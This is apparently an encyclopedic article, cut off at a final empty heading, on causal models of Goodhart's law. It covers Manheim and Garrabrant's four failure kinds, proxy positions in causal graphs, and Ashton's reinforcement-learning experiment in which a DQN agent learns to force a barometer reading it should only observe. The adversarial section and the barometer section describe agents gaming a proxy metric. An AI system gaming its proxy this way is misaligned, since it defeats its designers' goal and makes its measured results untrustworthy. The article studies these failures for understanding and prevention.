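# Causal models of proxies and of Goodhart failure

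## Causal models, proxies and four kinds of Goodhart failure

A proxy is a quantity that people measure and optimize in place of a goal that is hard to measure or state. For example, a university that wants good research may count papers, and a central bank that wants low inflation may watch the money supply. Proxies tend to get worse with use. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He offered no theory of why this happens. Researchers in AI alignment, machine learning, economics and statistics have since tried to develop one using causal graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. They draw the goal, the proxy and the optimizer's actions in a graph and ask what happens to the goal when someone optimizes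 the proxy.

The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), in a bibliography of its conference volumes, lists Goodhart's paper for its Sydney conference of July 1975 as the first reference to the law. The paper dealt with the new approach to monetary management that the British authorities had adopted in 1971. Goodhart called the experience troublesome in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). According to his later account, reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), central banks began to set targets for monetary aggregates (measures of the amount of money in the economy) in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had so far had the most stable relation to nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 could explain some of the breakdown, but it looked worst in the aggregates that the banks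 had picked as targets. Goodhart describes his statement of the law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

The EA Forum's entry on Goodhart's law gives the example of a university that promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish. Some researchers respond by sending flawed work to weak journals or splitting one paper into three. The university's goal, G, is the value of the research, and the proxy, M, is the number of papers. An action, A, is a variable that the optimizer sets directly, such as the hours a researcher spends on research.

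### One paper count, three meanings

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and a noise term that is independent of the other noise terms. The arrows from causes to effects form the causal graph, which has no loops. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, puts all the uncertainty into the noise terms: once they have their values, plain functions fix everything else. A simple model of the university has three equations:

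A = U_A
G = A + U_G
M = G + U_M

U_A is whatever makes some people work longer than others, U_G is luck in the research itself, and U_M is luck with referees. The graph is A → G → M, which is a directed path, meaning a chain of arrows that all point the same way. If we measure each variable as its distance from the department's average, and assume each noise term is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of M is 3, of which 2 comes through G.

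Selection means choosing among existing cases by their proxy value, without changing how they came about. Suppose a promotion committee picks people with M = 3. Since two thirds of the variance in M comes from G, the expected value of their research is two thirds of 3, or 2. The committee gets good researchers, though not as good as their paper counts suggest.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The intervention do(M = 3) replaces the equation M = G + U_M with M = 3 and leaves the other equations unchanged, including the one for G, so the expected value of the research stays at 0, the department's average. A researcher who cuts one paper into three comes close to making this intervention. The intervention do(A = 3) makes people work longer and leaves the equations for G and M intact, so both rise to 3 on average.

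When the paper count is 3, the expected research value is therefore 2 if someone selected for the count, 0 if they set the count, and 3 if they set the hours.

### The taxonomy

Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, proposed the most widely used classification of these failures. His *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) proposes that a proxy can break under optimization in at least four ways. Garrabrant recounts in MIRI's *New paper* (2018) that David Manheim then helped him write up the scheme more formally. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from a system with many possible states, each with a goal value and a metric value ("metric" is the paper's word for the proxy). A regulator who cannot act on the goal directly admits only states whose metric value reaches some threshold c. A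 Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relation between goal and metric collapse.

The formulas below simplify theirs, and the basketball examples are Garrabrant's. In most of the examples, height is the proxy and basketball ability is the goal, but the causal example reverses these roles.

| Kind | Mechanism | Basketball example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | M = G + noise, so a high M is partly high noise | Height helps, but the best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably not be as good |
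| Extremal | G = M + x up to some value of M, and G = M + y beyond it | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | G causes M, or something else causes both; raising M by another route leaves G where it was | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball, because good players are tall |
| Adversarial | Another agent makes high values of M coincide with what it wants | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

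Regressional failure is what happened to the promotion committee. Garrabrant considers it the most benign of the four and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever proxy and goal are not exactly the same. The sensible response is still to pick the highest M and to expect less than M promises. (This leans on well-behaved noise, such as the normal distribution; heavy-tailed errors can change the answer.)

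Extremal failure has two sources in Manheim and Garrabrant's account. The first is a model that was good enough only in the range where people observed it. For example, a statistician may fit a straight line because the higher-order terms are small in the available data, but selection then moves towards the region where those terms are large. The second is a relation that changes beyond some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for, which changes the relation between measured wind speed and wind damage.

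Adversarial failure is a broader category. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive, which gives the agent a reason to pursue the regulator's metric alongside its existing goals. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which people collected by breeding cobras. The researcher with the three thin papers fits this pattern because she raises her paper count through a cause the university did not account for. *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies the 1975 wording to a similar case, in which people manipulate the data that prediction models use to score them.

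This failure can also occur without any incentive, when the agent merely knows which metric the regulator will use. Suppose the metric is M_R = G_R + X, where X is noise as far as the regulator is concerned. The agent has its own goal G_A, unrelated to X, and can filter the states before the regulator selects among them. It keeps those in which the product G_A · X is high. If X averages zero, this product is uncorrelated with G_A over the full set of states. But the regulator then selects for high M_R, which favours large X, and among states with large X a high product means a high G_A, so the regulator's selection advances the agent's goal.

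In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critic found "adversarial" too broad to be of much use as a category and doubted that the original law had anything to do with regressional failure. The doubt has some basis, since Garrabrant himself calls adversarial failure the primary mechanism behind the original law, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart was discussing. Goodhart's own account is mostly about behaviour: people adjust to meet a target, and the authorities may adjust their own behaviour or overlook manipulation because they want to claim success. Still, regressional failure may well have played a part in 1975. Each central bank picked the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record, and a relation chosen for its record usually owes some of that record to luck, so it would have looked worse afterwards even if nobody had used it as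 a target.

### Why causal failure needs an intervention

Regressional and extremal failure can occur even when no one intervenes in the system. Predicting the result of selecting on M requires only the joint distribution of G and M (how often each pair of values occurs together). If a shared cause had produced the same joint distribution as the chain A → G → M, the committee's expected G for a count of 3 would still have been 2. An intervention, however, replaces one of the equations and so produces a new joint distribution, which depends on the arrows.

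Garrabrant's test for causal failure is whether the problem goes away when one samples a world in which the proxy happens to be high instead of making the proxy high. His example is choosing among algorithms by their scores on some test inputs. Choosing an algorithm does not affect how well it performs, so causal failure cannot arise, though the winner will probably have been a bit lucky on the test, which is regressional failure. A regulator who only selects avoids causal failure even with a wrong belief about the causal graph. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a regulator who thinks that the metric depends directly on the goal when in fact another variable lies between them. If the regulator only selects, the overlooked variable just adds noise.

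Accounts differ on whether causal failure requires a mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant write that it requires neither uncertainty nor a wrong understanding. They imagine a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills; enough windmills in one area change the wind, and the model no longer holds. Manheim, writing alone in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, says instead that causal failure is always a mistake of understanding, of a kind that caution does not easily prevent. His example is someone who gets rid of crop-eating birds and forgets that the birds also eat pests. Mateusz traces every Goodhart failure to some misunderstanding of how intervention, target and measure are related. He argues that, strictly speaking, intervening on a causal diagram's nodes cannot change the diagram, and that if the structure seems to break, the diagram was missing something. On this reading,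 the planner's diagram lacked an arrow from the number of windmills to the wind speed.

These positions are closer than they sound. The intervention changes how wind speed relates to everything else, so the old correlation would fail even for a planner with a complete diagram. She would expect it to fail, whereas the mistake is to keep trusting it.

### The three causal cases

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where a regulator can intervene and thereby break the relation between goal and metric.

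The regulator may set X, a shared cause of the goal G and the metric M, in a graph where X → G and X → M. Take G = X + U_G and M = X + U_M, with every variance equal to 1. G and M then have a correlation of 0.5, all of it due to X. If the regulator fixes X at a high value, G and M both rise on average. But X no longer varies, so the remaining differences in M are unrelated to G, and the correlation falls to zero. Selecting by M after that does nothing to improve G. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests on which students' scores correlate. A teacher who trains general test-taking skill changes one of the reasons the same students do well on both, so the scores will probably correlate less afterwards. The students need not be worse off, but more extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones.

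This case is broader than the causal failure Garrabrant described in 2017, in which someone raises the proxy and the goal does not rise with it. Here the goal can rise the first time, but the metric stops being useful afterwards. In the broad sense, causal Goodhart failure means that a proxy stops tracking the goal because the optimizer's own intervention changes the relation between them, which covers both cases.

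The second place is an intermediary, a variable X on the chain G → X → M. In the university, X might be the number of manuscripts a researcher finishes, if better research leads to more manuscripts and more manuscripts lead to more papers. A dean who orders every researcher to submit six manuscripts a year sets X from outside. The paper count may well rise, but it no longer depends on the value of the research, and the order does not necessarily increase that value.

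Finally, the regulator can set only the metric itself, as in do(M = 3) in the university model. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who changes the grades. Because she has overwritten them, it no longer matters how they were connected to learning. If she changes only some of the grades, they still measure learning, but less well.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's graph, the intermediary lies on a path from the goal to the metric, so the metric is an effect of the goal. The word "intermediary" can be misread as meaning a proxy that leads to the goal, such as the number of vaccinated children for a health ministry that wants fewer cases of measles. In that example the order is A → M → G, and setting M does change G. None of the three causal cases contains such a path from metric to goal. Manheim and Garrabrant do mention metrics that cause the goal, but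 they classify these cases as selection failures, where a second cause of the goal that the regulator has ignored adds to the noise. The difference matters because Garrabrant advises anyone who means to change a proxy to check first that it causes the goal.

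## Where a proxy can sit in a causal graph

Three different causal graphs can produce the same records of a proxy and a goal, so those records alone are not enough to tell whether one causes the other. The effect of raising the proxy depends on which graph is correct.

### Three graphs with the same data

Suppose G and M each have mean 0 and variance 1, are jointly normal, and have a correlation of 0.5. Any of these models could have produced the data:

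Descendant: M = 0.5G + noise
Mediator: G = 0.5M + noise
Confounded correlate: M = √0.5·X + noise and G = √0.5·X + noise

The noise terms are independent, with variance 0.5 in the confounded model and 0.75 in the others, and X has variance 1. A descendant is a proxy that the goal causes, like the university's paper count. A mediator lies between the actions and the goal, like the number of vaccinated children. A confounded correlate shares a cause with the goal, as one test score does with another when both depend on general test-taking skill.

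The means, the variances and the correlation determine a joint normal distribution. These are the same in all three models, so collecting more pairs of M and G will never distinguish the models. Selecting cases by M doesn't require knowing which model is right, because among cases with M = 2, the mean of G is 1 in every model, and about 88% of these cases have an above-average G.

Interventions give different answers:

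| Model | Mean G among cases with M = 2 | Mean G after do(M = 2) | Mean M after do(G = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descendant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mediator | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Confounded correlate | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the mediator model, M appears in the equation for G, so setting M = 2 moves the mean of G to 1. In the other models, the equation for G does not contain M, so the mean of G stays at 0, although someone relying on the old data would expect 1.

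An experiment that sets M can therefore identify a mediator, but it can't distinguish a descendant from a confounded correlate. Setting G would distinguish them, but someone who could set G directly would rarely need a proxy. Measuring X is sometimes easier, and in the confounded model, M and G are uncorrelated among cases with the same X.

### When the proxy causes the goal and the goal still falls

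It would be tempting to conclude that mediators are safe. But an action can raise a mediator and harm the goal by another route. Take a health ministry whose goal is the overall health of children and whose proxy is the number of vaccinations. It raises the number by moving nurses from treating sick children to vaccinating healthy ones. Let A be the number of nurses it moves, in suitable units:

M = A + noise
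G = 0.5M − 0.8A + noise

If the noise in M has variance 1 and the noise in G has variance 0.75, this is exactly the mediator model while A stays at 0. The old data show a correlation of 0.5. A trial that raised vaccinations by some other means, say with volunteers, would confirm that raising M by 2 raises G by 1. But when the ministry sets A = 2, M rises to 2 and the mean of G is 0.5 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. Each unit of A adds 0.5 to health through vaccination and subtracts 0.8 through lost treatment, so increasing A further lowers health further. If lost treatment reduced health by only 0.3 per unit, A = 2 would still improve health by 0.4, but the ministry would have expected 1.

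So checking that the proxy causes the goal is not enough, because the action may have other effects. Manheim argues in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that even randomized trials do not reveal a causal structure well unless they test every combination of factors, and the example supports this. The volunteer trial measured the effect of vaccination correctly but did not test the effect of moving nurses. A trial of the actual policy would have found the harm if someone had measured children's health as well as vaccinations.

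*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) gives a more extreme case of the same structure. An agent divides a fixed stock of resources among N people. The proxy is the average amount per person. The goal is that average minus 1,000,000 for each person above or below the original population size. If the agent can control N, the proxy is highest when only one person is left and receives everything. N is a cause of both the proxy and the goal, and reducing it raises the proxy but lowers the goal.

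*A Model of Goodhart's Law* also gives a general test for this kind of danger. A variable v that the agent's behaviour can influence is a potential problem if increasing v raises either the proxy or the goal while the other falls or does not change. The paper calls all such cases "tampering", which is broader than the usual sense of interfering with the measurement. The test also flags variables that improve the goal without changing the proxy. These are a missed opportunity for the designer but do no damage by themselves. The paper leaves open the question of when a causal model contains a tampering mechanism.

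### Two conditions for safety

The equations of a structural causal model give two sufficient conditions for ruling the problem out, one for proxies that are descendants and one for proxies that are mediators. Both conditions concern the average result of each action, so an action chosen for having the best of many measured results can still disappoint if luck raised its measurement.

A descendant is safe if every directed path from the actions to the proxy passes through the goal. A directed path from an action to the proxy that does not pass through the goal is a side path, so the condition is that there are no side paths. To see why it works, substitute the equations for all the variables between G and M into one another until only this is left:

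M = f(G, U)

Here U stands for noise and all other causes of M that the actions cannot affect. With U fixed, an action can change M only by changing G. If f increases with G, in any particular case an action that raised the proxy M must have raised the goal G.

Averages need something more, because an optimizer usually has to choose before it knows how things will turn out. Suppose that the measure is linear, M = bG + U, with b greater than 0. Then

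E[M | do(A = a)] = b·E[G | do(A = a)] + E[U]

The last term is the same for every action, so the action with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected goal. With a curved measure, the two can differ. Let M = G², with G never negative. One action gives G = 3 for certain, so M = 9. Another gives G = 0 or G = 5 with equal chances, so the expected goal is 2.5 and the expected proxy is 12.5. The optimizer chooses the gamble, which has the lower expected goal, even though the graph has no side path and more G always means more M. A measure with a ceiling, such as an exam with a maximum mark, curves the other way, so an optimizer using it undervalues a chance of exceptional results.

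In an appendix to the typology, Mateusz argues that when the outcomes of actions are certain, it can be enough to know how the outcomes rank. When they are uncertain, one essentially needs a utility function, which also measures how much better one outcome is than another. A proxy that ranks outcomes correctly but gets the size of the differences wrong can still rank gambles wrongly.

Now add a side path. A researcher has two units of time and divides them between research, A, and splitting papers, B:

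G = A + noise
M = 0.5G + 0.9B + noise

If she spends all her time on research, the expected goal is 2 and the expected proxy is 1. If she spends it all on splitting papers, the expected goal is 0 and the expected proxy is 1.8, so she will choose splitting if she maximizes the paper count. But if splitting added only 0.4 per unit of time, the expected proxy would be 0.8, and she would choose research. A side path therefore makes failure possible, but whether an optimizer uses it depends on how much the same effort would raise the proxy elsewhere.

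The condition for mediators usually involves several of them. A set of mediators is safe to optimize if it blocks every directed path from the actions to the goal and the optimizer knows the effect of the whole set on the goal. The ministry's vaccination count blocks one of two paths. Let T be the amount of treatment that sick children receive, which falls by one unit for each unit of nurses moved, so T = −A. The equation for health is then

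G = 0.5M + 0.8T + noise

M and T together block both paths. At A = 2, the score 0.5M + 0.8T is −0.6, which equals the expected value of G, so a ministry that maximizes this score leaves the nurses where they are. *Constructing Goodhart* applies the same idea to a nail factory, where the number, size and strength of the nails together determine their economic value.

Knowing the mediators' effect on the goal is as important as blocking the paths. If the ministry had believed that treatment was worth 0.2 per unit instead of 0.8, the score at A = 2 would have been +0.6, and the ministry would have moved the nurses. It also can't take the weights directly from old data, because in the confounded model the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.5 even though M has no effect on G. If the mediators' effect is not linear, one must also assume that no hidden cause influences both the mediators and the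 goal, since otherwise their average effect depends on which cases the action moves.

The direct effects of an action always form a blocking set, unless the goal is one of them, because every path out of the action begins with a direct effect. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) proposes a parallel rule for judgments of value. One example is an antibiotic whose direct effects are symptom relief and an adverse reaction. Once a doctor takes as given whether each effect occurs, a risk factor for the reaction has no further bearing on the value of giving the drug.

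The blocking rule follows from the equations, whereas Vassend's rule is a requirement on what a rational person's values should look like, given their causal beliefs. But both rules can mislead if the graph leaves out a relevant variable. Vassend requires the graph to include every shared effect of any two of its variables, and someone may value orange juice and a medicine independently until they learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. Similarly, a ministry that never thought about the nurses' other work would have drawn a graph in which M alone blocked every path. Manheim points out in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that telling an optimizer to keep its side effects small does not solve this, because the optimizer would estimate those side effects with the same faulty model.

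### Names for positions and mistakes

Mateusz credits Justin Shovelain with the ideas behind the typology. Shovelain's earlier scheme classifies a proxy as a parent, child or sibling of the goal, or as disconnected from it.

Money is a parent of happiness, and pursuing it works until more money adds little and the person gives up free time and friendships to get it. A water test for a few common contaminants is a child of water quality. It misses other contaminants, and if someone who wants a good result also chooses which chemicals to test for, that choice adds a side path to the result. A hiring test result is a sibling of job performance, since both depend on skill, and it becomes less useful when applicants learn the questions in advance. The number of pirates has fallen over the past two centuries while the world has warmed, but the two are disconnected in the graph, so increasing the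 number of pirates would not lower temperatures.

These are roughly the positions in the three-graph example, plus the disconnected proxy. A disconnected proxy correlates with the goal because of chance or two unrelated trends, and do(M = 2) again leaves the mean of G at 0. Whether a proxy is safe depends on where the actions enter the graph, but the family names describe only how the proxy relates to the goal. For example, the paper count is a child of research value for everyone, but it is safe only when doing better research is the only way to raise it.

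The later typology classifies an agent's mistakes instead of the proxies. An agent can be wrong about the structure of the graph (which variables exist and which arrows connect them), about a function (the strength or shape of a cause's effect), or about randomness (the distribution of a noise term). For example, an agent makes a structural error if it mistakes a descendant for a mediator, and a functional error if it estimates the value of treatment at 0.2 when it is 0.8.

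Mateusz's examples of structural error include the statistician Abraham Wald's work on American bombers in the Second World War. The damage on returning aircraft showed where a bomber could be hit and still get home, so Wald proposed adding armour where the returning planes were unscathed. Another example is the "blue zones", regions known for having many very old residents. More recent evidence suggests that poor record keeping, which allowed fraud, accounts for many of the exceptional ages. If so, the number of recorded centenarians has a cause other than longevity.

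Errors about randomness are often harmless. If the noise is added to the goal, misjudging it changes the forecast but not which action is best. Such errors matter when the best action depends on the noise. For example, a town building a flood wall should base its height on how often floods of each size occur. If the town treats extreme floods as much rarer than they are, it will build the wall too low.

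Each error can arise in three ways. The agent may have learned something false; it may have learned something true that stopped being true before it acted; or its model would have remained true but for its own action, which had effects through channels missing from the model. The ministry belongs in the last group. Its model of vaccination and health was accurate until it moved the nurses. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* similarly separates changes that the agent brings about from changes that come from outside. (Whether an intervention can ever change the graph itself is a separate dispute.)

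The typology handles interventions better than selection. Mateusz explains regressional failure by supposing that the intervention affects the measure directly, through a side path, as well as through the goal. But the university's promotion committee did not intervene, and its shortfall came entirely from luck with referees, which is an ordinary noise term. A correct graph with no side path would have produced the same shortfall.

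Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, conclude that a model that learns from causally structured data without taking that structure into account ends up with a proxy that no longer matches the goal. They distinguish three structures: confounding, a new structure called "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each contains a goal, a proxy, the covariates from which the model learns and, where applicable, hidden variables. The graphs above have no covariates, only actions, proxies, goals and their causes. Covariates matter because a model can rely on an input that predicts the proxy for the wrong reason, even before anyone has acted on the proxy.

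### Whether every failure is a mistake

Unlike Manheim and Garrabrant, Mateusz attributes every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding. The two accounts contradict each other only if "failure" means the same thing in both.

Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart failure" to mean a collapse of the statistical relation between goal and proxy. Mateusz's definition requires both that the goal changes less favourably than the agent expected and that the agent, on learning this, sees that it should have intervened differently. The models above show that either kind of failure can occur without the other.

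| Case | Correlation of M and G afterwards | Mean of G | Regret? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who knows the confounded graph sets X = 2 | 0 | 1.4, as expected | No |
| The ministry sets A = 2, expecting G = 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | Yes |
| Someone takes a descendant for a mediator and sets M = 2, expecting G = 1 | None, since M no longer varies | 0 | Yes |

The person who sets X destroys the correlation on purpose and improves the goal. This is the shared-cause case of causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, but it involves no mistake. The ministry's case is the reverse. Districts with more vaccinations than their neighbours still have healthier children, and the correlation across districts is still 0.5, but health is 1.6 lower than before at any given number of vaccinations. One could also call this drop a change in the statistical relation, but a ministry that monitored only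 the correlation would not notice it.

So both claims can be true, though Mateusz's is close to true by definition, because an agent that knows everything relevant about its actions, its goal and its measurements will choose the best action available and have nothing to regret. The claim also holds only for what Mateusz calls a Goodhart "failure", not for a Goodhart "problem". A footnote defines a problem as a case in which the correlation between an intervention variable and the target collapses under optimization, and a failure as a problem left unaddressed. A teacher who knowingly gives every student the same grade can make the correlation between grades and learning collapse without misunderstanding anything, which is a problem by this definition but involves no mistake.

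Some of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as a mistake. Later in their paper, Manheim and Garrabrant attribute causal effects to mistaken or missing understanding "or simple lack of foresight". Mateusz considers two sources of trouble, ignorance and limits on computation, but merges them, arguing that knowledge itself comes from inference. On that view, a planner who had all the facts but failed to work out what they implied has misunderstood the situation. Manheim and Garrabrant would presumably say she lacked foresight.

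A lost correlation between proxy and goal is also a poor sign of harm when someone only selects on the proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call a case "benign" when the correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter but the goal keeps rising towards its maximum. In the "strong" case the goal falls towards its minimum. The university's model is benign. The correlation between research value and paper count is 0.82 across the whole department, 0.46 among researchers with a count above 3, and 0.32 among those with a count above 6. Mean research value still rises, from 2.5 in the group above 3 to 4.3 in the group above 6. The paper count no longer separates the best candidates from one another very well, but that is not a good reason for the committee to stop using it.

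*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* proposes a criterion that fits these cases better than correlation does. The paper treats optimization as a feedback system, like the Watt governor, which adjusts the supply of steam to match demand. The criterion is whether improvements in the surrogate (the proxy) continue to be matched by improvements in the target. The ministry's policy fails this test as soon as it moves the first nurse, even though the correlation is still intact. The university's committee passes, although the correlation fades. The person who set X also passes, but only once, because M is no guide to G afterwards.

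## A learning agent that presses the barometer

In the examples so far, a person or an institution chose the proxy. A learning program can also pick up a proxy by itself, even when its reward depends on the real goal. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2021) shows this with a toy problem in which a dog has to dress for a walk and can press a button on a barometer. The barometer reading is a confounded correlate of the weather, because air pressure causes both.

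### The dog's problem

The dog lives in Scotland, where it is either raining or sunny. In each period it can wait, press the button, leave with its coat on, or leave without the coat. Leaving ends the episode, and the reward depends on the weather in the next period, when the dog is out walking:

| | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coat | 4 | −8 |
| No coat | −8 | 8 |

Waiting and pressing the button each cost 1, and a discount factor of 0.95 makes each reward count for 5% less with every period that passes before it arrives. The dog can see the barometer and the current weather, but not the pressure. The graph has these arrows:

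pressure now → reading now
pressure now → weather in the next period
button press now → reading in the next period

An untouched barometer matches the pressure 90% of the time. Sun follows high pressure 90% of the time, and rain follows low pressure equally often. Pressing a button makes the next reading high whatever the pressure is, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. In the first experiment the pressure has no autocorrelation, so it is equally likely to be high or low in every period, regardless of what it was before.

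If the agent hasn't pressed the button, the chance of sun after a high reading is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so leaving without a coat is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 on average. After a low reading without a press, the best way to leave is with the coat, which is worth 0.82 × 4 − 0.18 × 8 = 1.84 on average. If the agent has pressed the button, the reading carries no information about the pressure, so the chance of sun is 0.5 and leaving without a coat is worth 0 on average.

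These values give the average total reward, before discounting, of three simple strategies:

| Strategy | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Wait for a high reading, then leave without a coat | 5.12 − 1 = 4.12 |
| Leave at once, dressed for the reading | (5.12 + 1.84)/2 = 3.48 |
| If the reading is low, press the button; then leave without a coat | (5.12 − 1)/2 = 2.06 |

Half of all genuine readings are high, so the dog that waits has to wait one period on average. The dog that presses the button does worse than it would if the barometer had no button.

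### What the algorithms learned

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, which is the rule that picks an action from what the program observes. Ashton tested two standard algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network) uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy directly, along with an estimate of how much reward to expect. Ashton used publicly available versions of both, with default settings and small networks. He trained each algorithm ten times, for 100,000 episodes with DQN and 20,000 with A2C, and evaluated the policies over 10,000 episodes.

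When the pressure was hidden, DQN learned to press the button in all 10 runs, with a mean reward of 2.05. A2C learned to wait for a genuine high reading in all 10, with a mean reward of 4.15. Both means are very close to the calculated values.

Ashton also ran a version in which the dog could see the pressure. DQN then learned to wait for high pressure in all ten runs and earned 5.39, so it could solve the problem when it had the right information. A2C learned to wait in only seven runs. In the other three it left at once, dressed for the barometer reading. Its mean over all ten runs was 4.80.

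In the second experiment, the pressure has a 75% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. Low pressure now tends to last, so it makes less sense to wait for it to pass. The current weather also becomes useful, since it is a clue to the pressure one period ago. The best strategy Ashton identifies is to leave at once, dressed for the reading, unless the barometer is low while the sun is shining. The dog then waits a period, because the two clues conflict and leaving with the coat is worth only 0.82, compared with 2.36 when the barometer is low and it is raining.

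With the pressure hidden, A2C found this strategy in 10 of 10 runs and earned 3.58. DQN pressed the button at every low reading in eight runs. In the other two it did slightly better by pressing unless the barometer was high and the sun was out. DQN's mean reward was 0.87. Pressing does more damage here because the low pressure will probably still be there when the dog leaves. After a low reading and a button press, the chance of sun is 0.34, and leaving without a coat is worth −2.56.

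### Why the button looked good

Ashton suspects that the cause is DQN's replay memory, a store of past steps from which the algorithm draws random batches for training. Each entry contains one observation, the action taken, the reward and the next observation. The entry for a walk without a coat therefore includes the preceding high reading, but doesn't show whether the dog had just pressed the button. As a result, the algorithm averages good walks after genuine high readings with disappointing walks after button presses.

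Ashton also points out that DQN is off-policy, so it can learn about one policy from experience gathered under another. Rewards the dog earned while leaving the button alone can then count in favour of pressing it. A2C is on-policy and learns only from what its current policy does. Ashton was surprised that A2C succeeded, because it had the same incomplete observations as DQN. He thinks the current policy may serve as a kind of record of past actions.

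The probabilities in the first experiment allow a rough check of this idea. Suppose that DQN's estimates are exact averages over its memory. The estimated value of a high reading is then 5.12 times the share of high readings that are honest. The estimated value of pressing the button is 0.95 times that, minus the cost of 1. How good the button looks depends on how the dog has been behaving:

| The dog's past behaviour | High readings due to the button | Estimated value of a high reading | Estimated value of pressing |
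| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost never presses | about 0% | 5.12 | 3.86 |
| Chooses among the four actions at random | 40% | 3.07 | 1.92 |
| Presses at every low reading | 50% | 2.56 | 1.43 |

The true value of pressing and then leaving without a coat is −1 in every row. But in the first two rows pressing seems better than putting on the coat, which is worth 1.84. It also seems better than waiting, because both reduce the reward by 1 and only the button guarantees a high reading.

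So the button looks best to a dog that has hardly ever used it. This is causal Goodhart failure inside the learning process. The reading predicts the weather well as long as the dog leaves it alone, which makes it seem worth forcing. A dog that pressed the button at every low reading would eventually have enough bad walks to learn to prefer the coat. A replay memory slows this learning because it still holds experience from early in training, when the dog acted mostly at random.

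The calculation supports Ashton's hypothesis, but he did not measure what was in the memory. The calculation also doesn't explain why DQN ended up pressing in all ten runs, since 1.92 is so close to 1.84.

Another possible cause is that DQN bootstraps, meaning that it estimates the value of an action partly from its own estimate of the situation that follows. It can learn to value pressing without ever seeing a complete episode in which pressing helped, as long as it learns that pressing leads to a high reading and that high readings have some value on average. A method that averaged the total reward of whole episodes would find that pressing and leaving without a coat gets −1, even if it completely confused the two kinds of high reading. According to the chapter *Monte Carlo Methods* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, methods that do not bootstrap may in general suffer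 less when the current observation leaves out something relevant about the past.

A2C typically adds up several steps of actual rewards before it uses an estimate, and most of the dog's episodes last only a few steps. DQN and A2C differ both in bootstrapping and in whose experience they learn from, so we can't tell from Ashton's experiment which difference explains A2C's success. I think bootstrapping is the more likely explanation. An on-policy learner that bootstrapped at every step would be in the first row of the table as soon as it stopped pressing, and the button would look attractive to it again.

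### The missing action

Ashton raises the objection that his experiment is unfair to the dog, because the problem has a hidden variable and he did not use the methods that exist for such problems. DQN assumes a Markov decision process. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) explain in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that a finite set of state variables is enough to summarize the history in such a process. The dog's observations are not enough, because a genuine high reading looks the same as a forced one.

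In the first experiment, adding the previous action to the observation would be enough to fix the problem. The button affects only the next reading, so the dog could tell exactly which readings to ignore. DQN should then learn that leaving without a coat after a press is worth 0, and the dog would no longer have a reason to press the button.

Ashton accepts that a longer history might solve the problem but denies that his example is a straw man. He argues that real applications almost certainly contain hidden variables, and that the effects of an action can last so long that no practical amount of history covers them. This is plausible, but his experiment doesn't test it, since remembering one action would have been enough to solve the problem there. The experiment does show that a standard algorithm with incomplete observations can learn to force an indicator that it should only read. Ashton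 says further work is needed to see whether A2C's success is consistent or an artefact of this environment.

Later work offers a way to detect when an agent's observations leave out relevant parts of the state. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) compare two estimates of the same value, one that bootstraps at every step and one based on complete episodes. They prove that the estimates agree whenever the observations form a Markov decision process, and almost always disagree in a broad class of problems where the observations do not.

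One example is a T-shaped maze in which the colour of the first square shows which way to turn at the junction. An agent that sees only its current square has lost this information by the time it gets there. If it treats each square as a complete description of its situation, it will conclude that going up succeeds half the time, even though going up always succeeds after a blue start.

For a dog that presses at every low reading, the bootstrapped estimate for pressing would be roughly 1.4 and the complete-episode estimate −1, so comparing them should reveal the problem. Allen and colleagues also train an agent with a memory to reduce the gap between the two estimates. On a set of harder problems, this agent often did significantly better than an otherwise similar agent without the extra training signal, and never did worse. This supports the view that the dog's main problem is missing history,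 and that the replay memory is one way the missing history leads to a bad policy.

### Evidence from one's own actions

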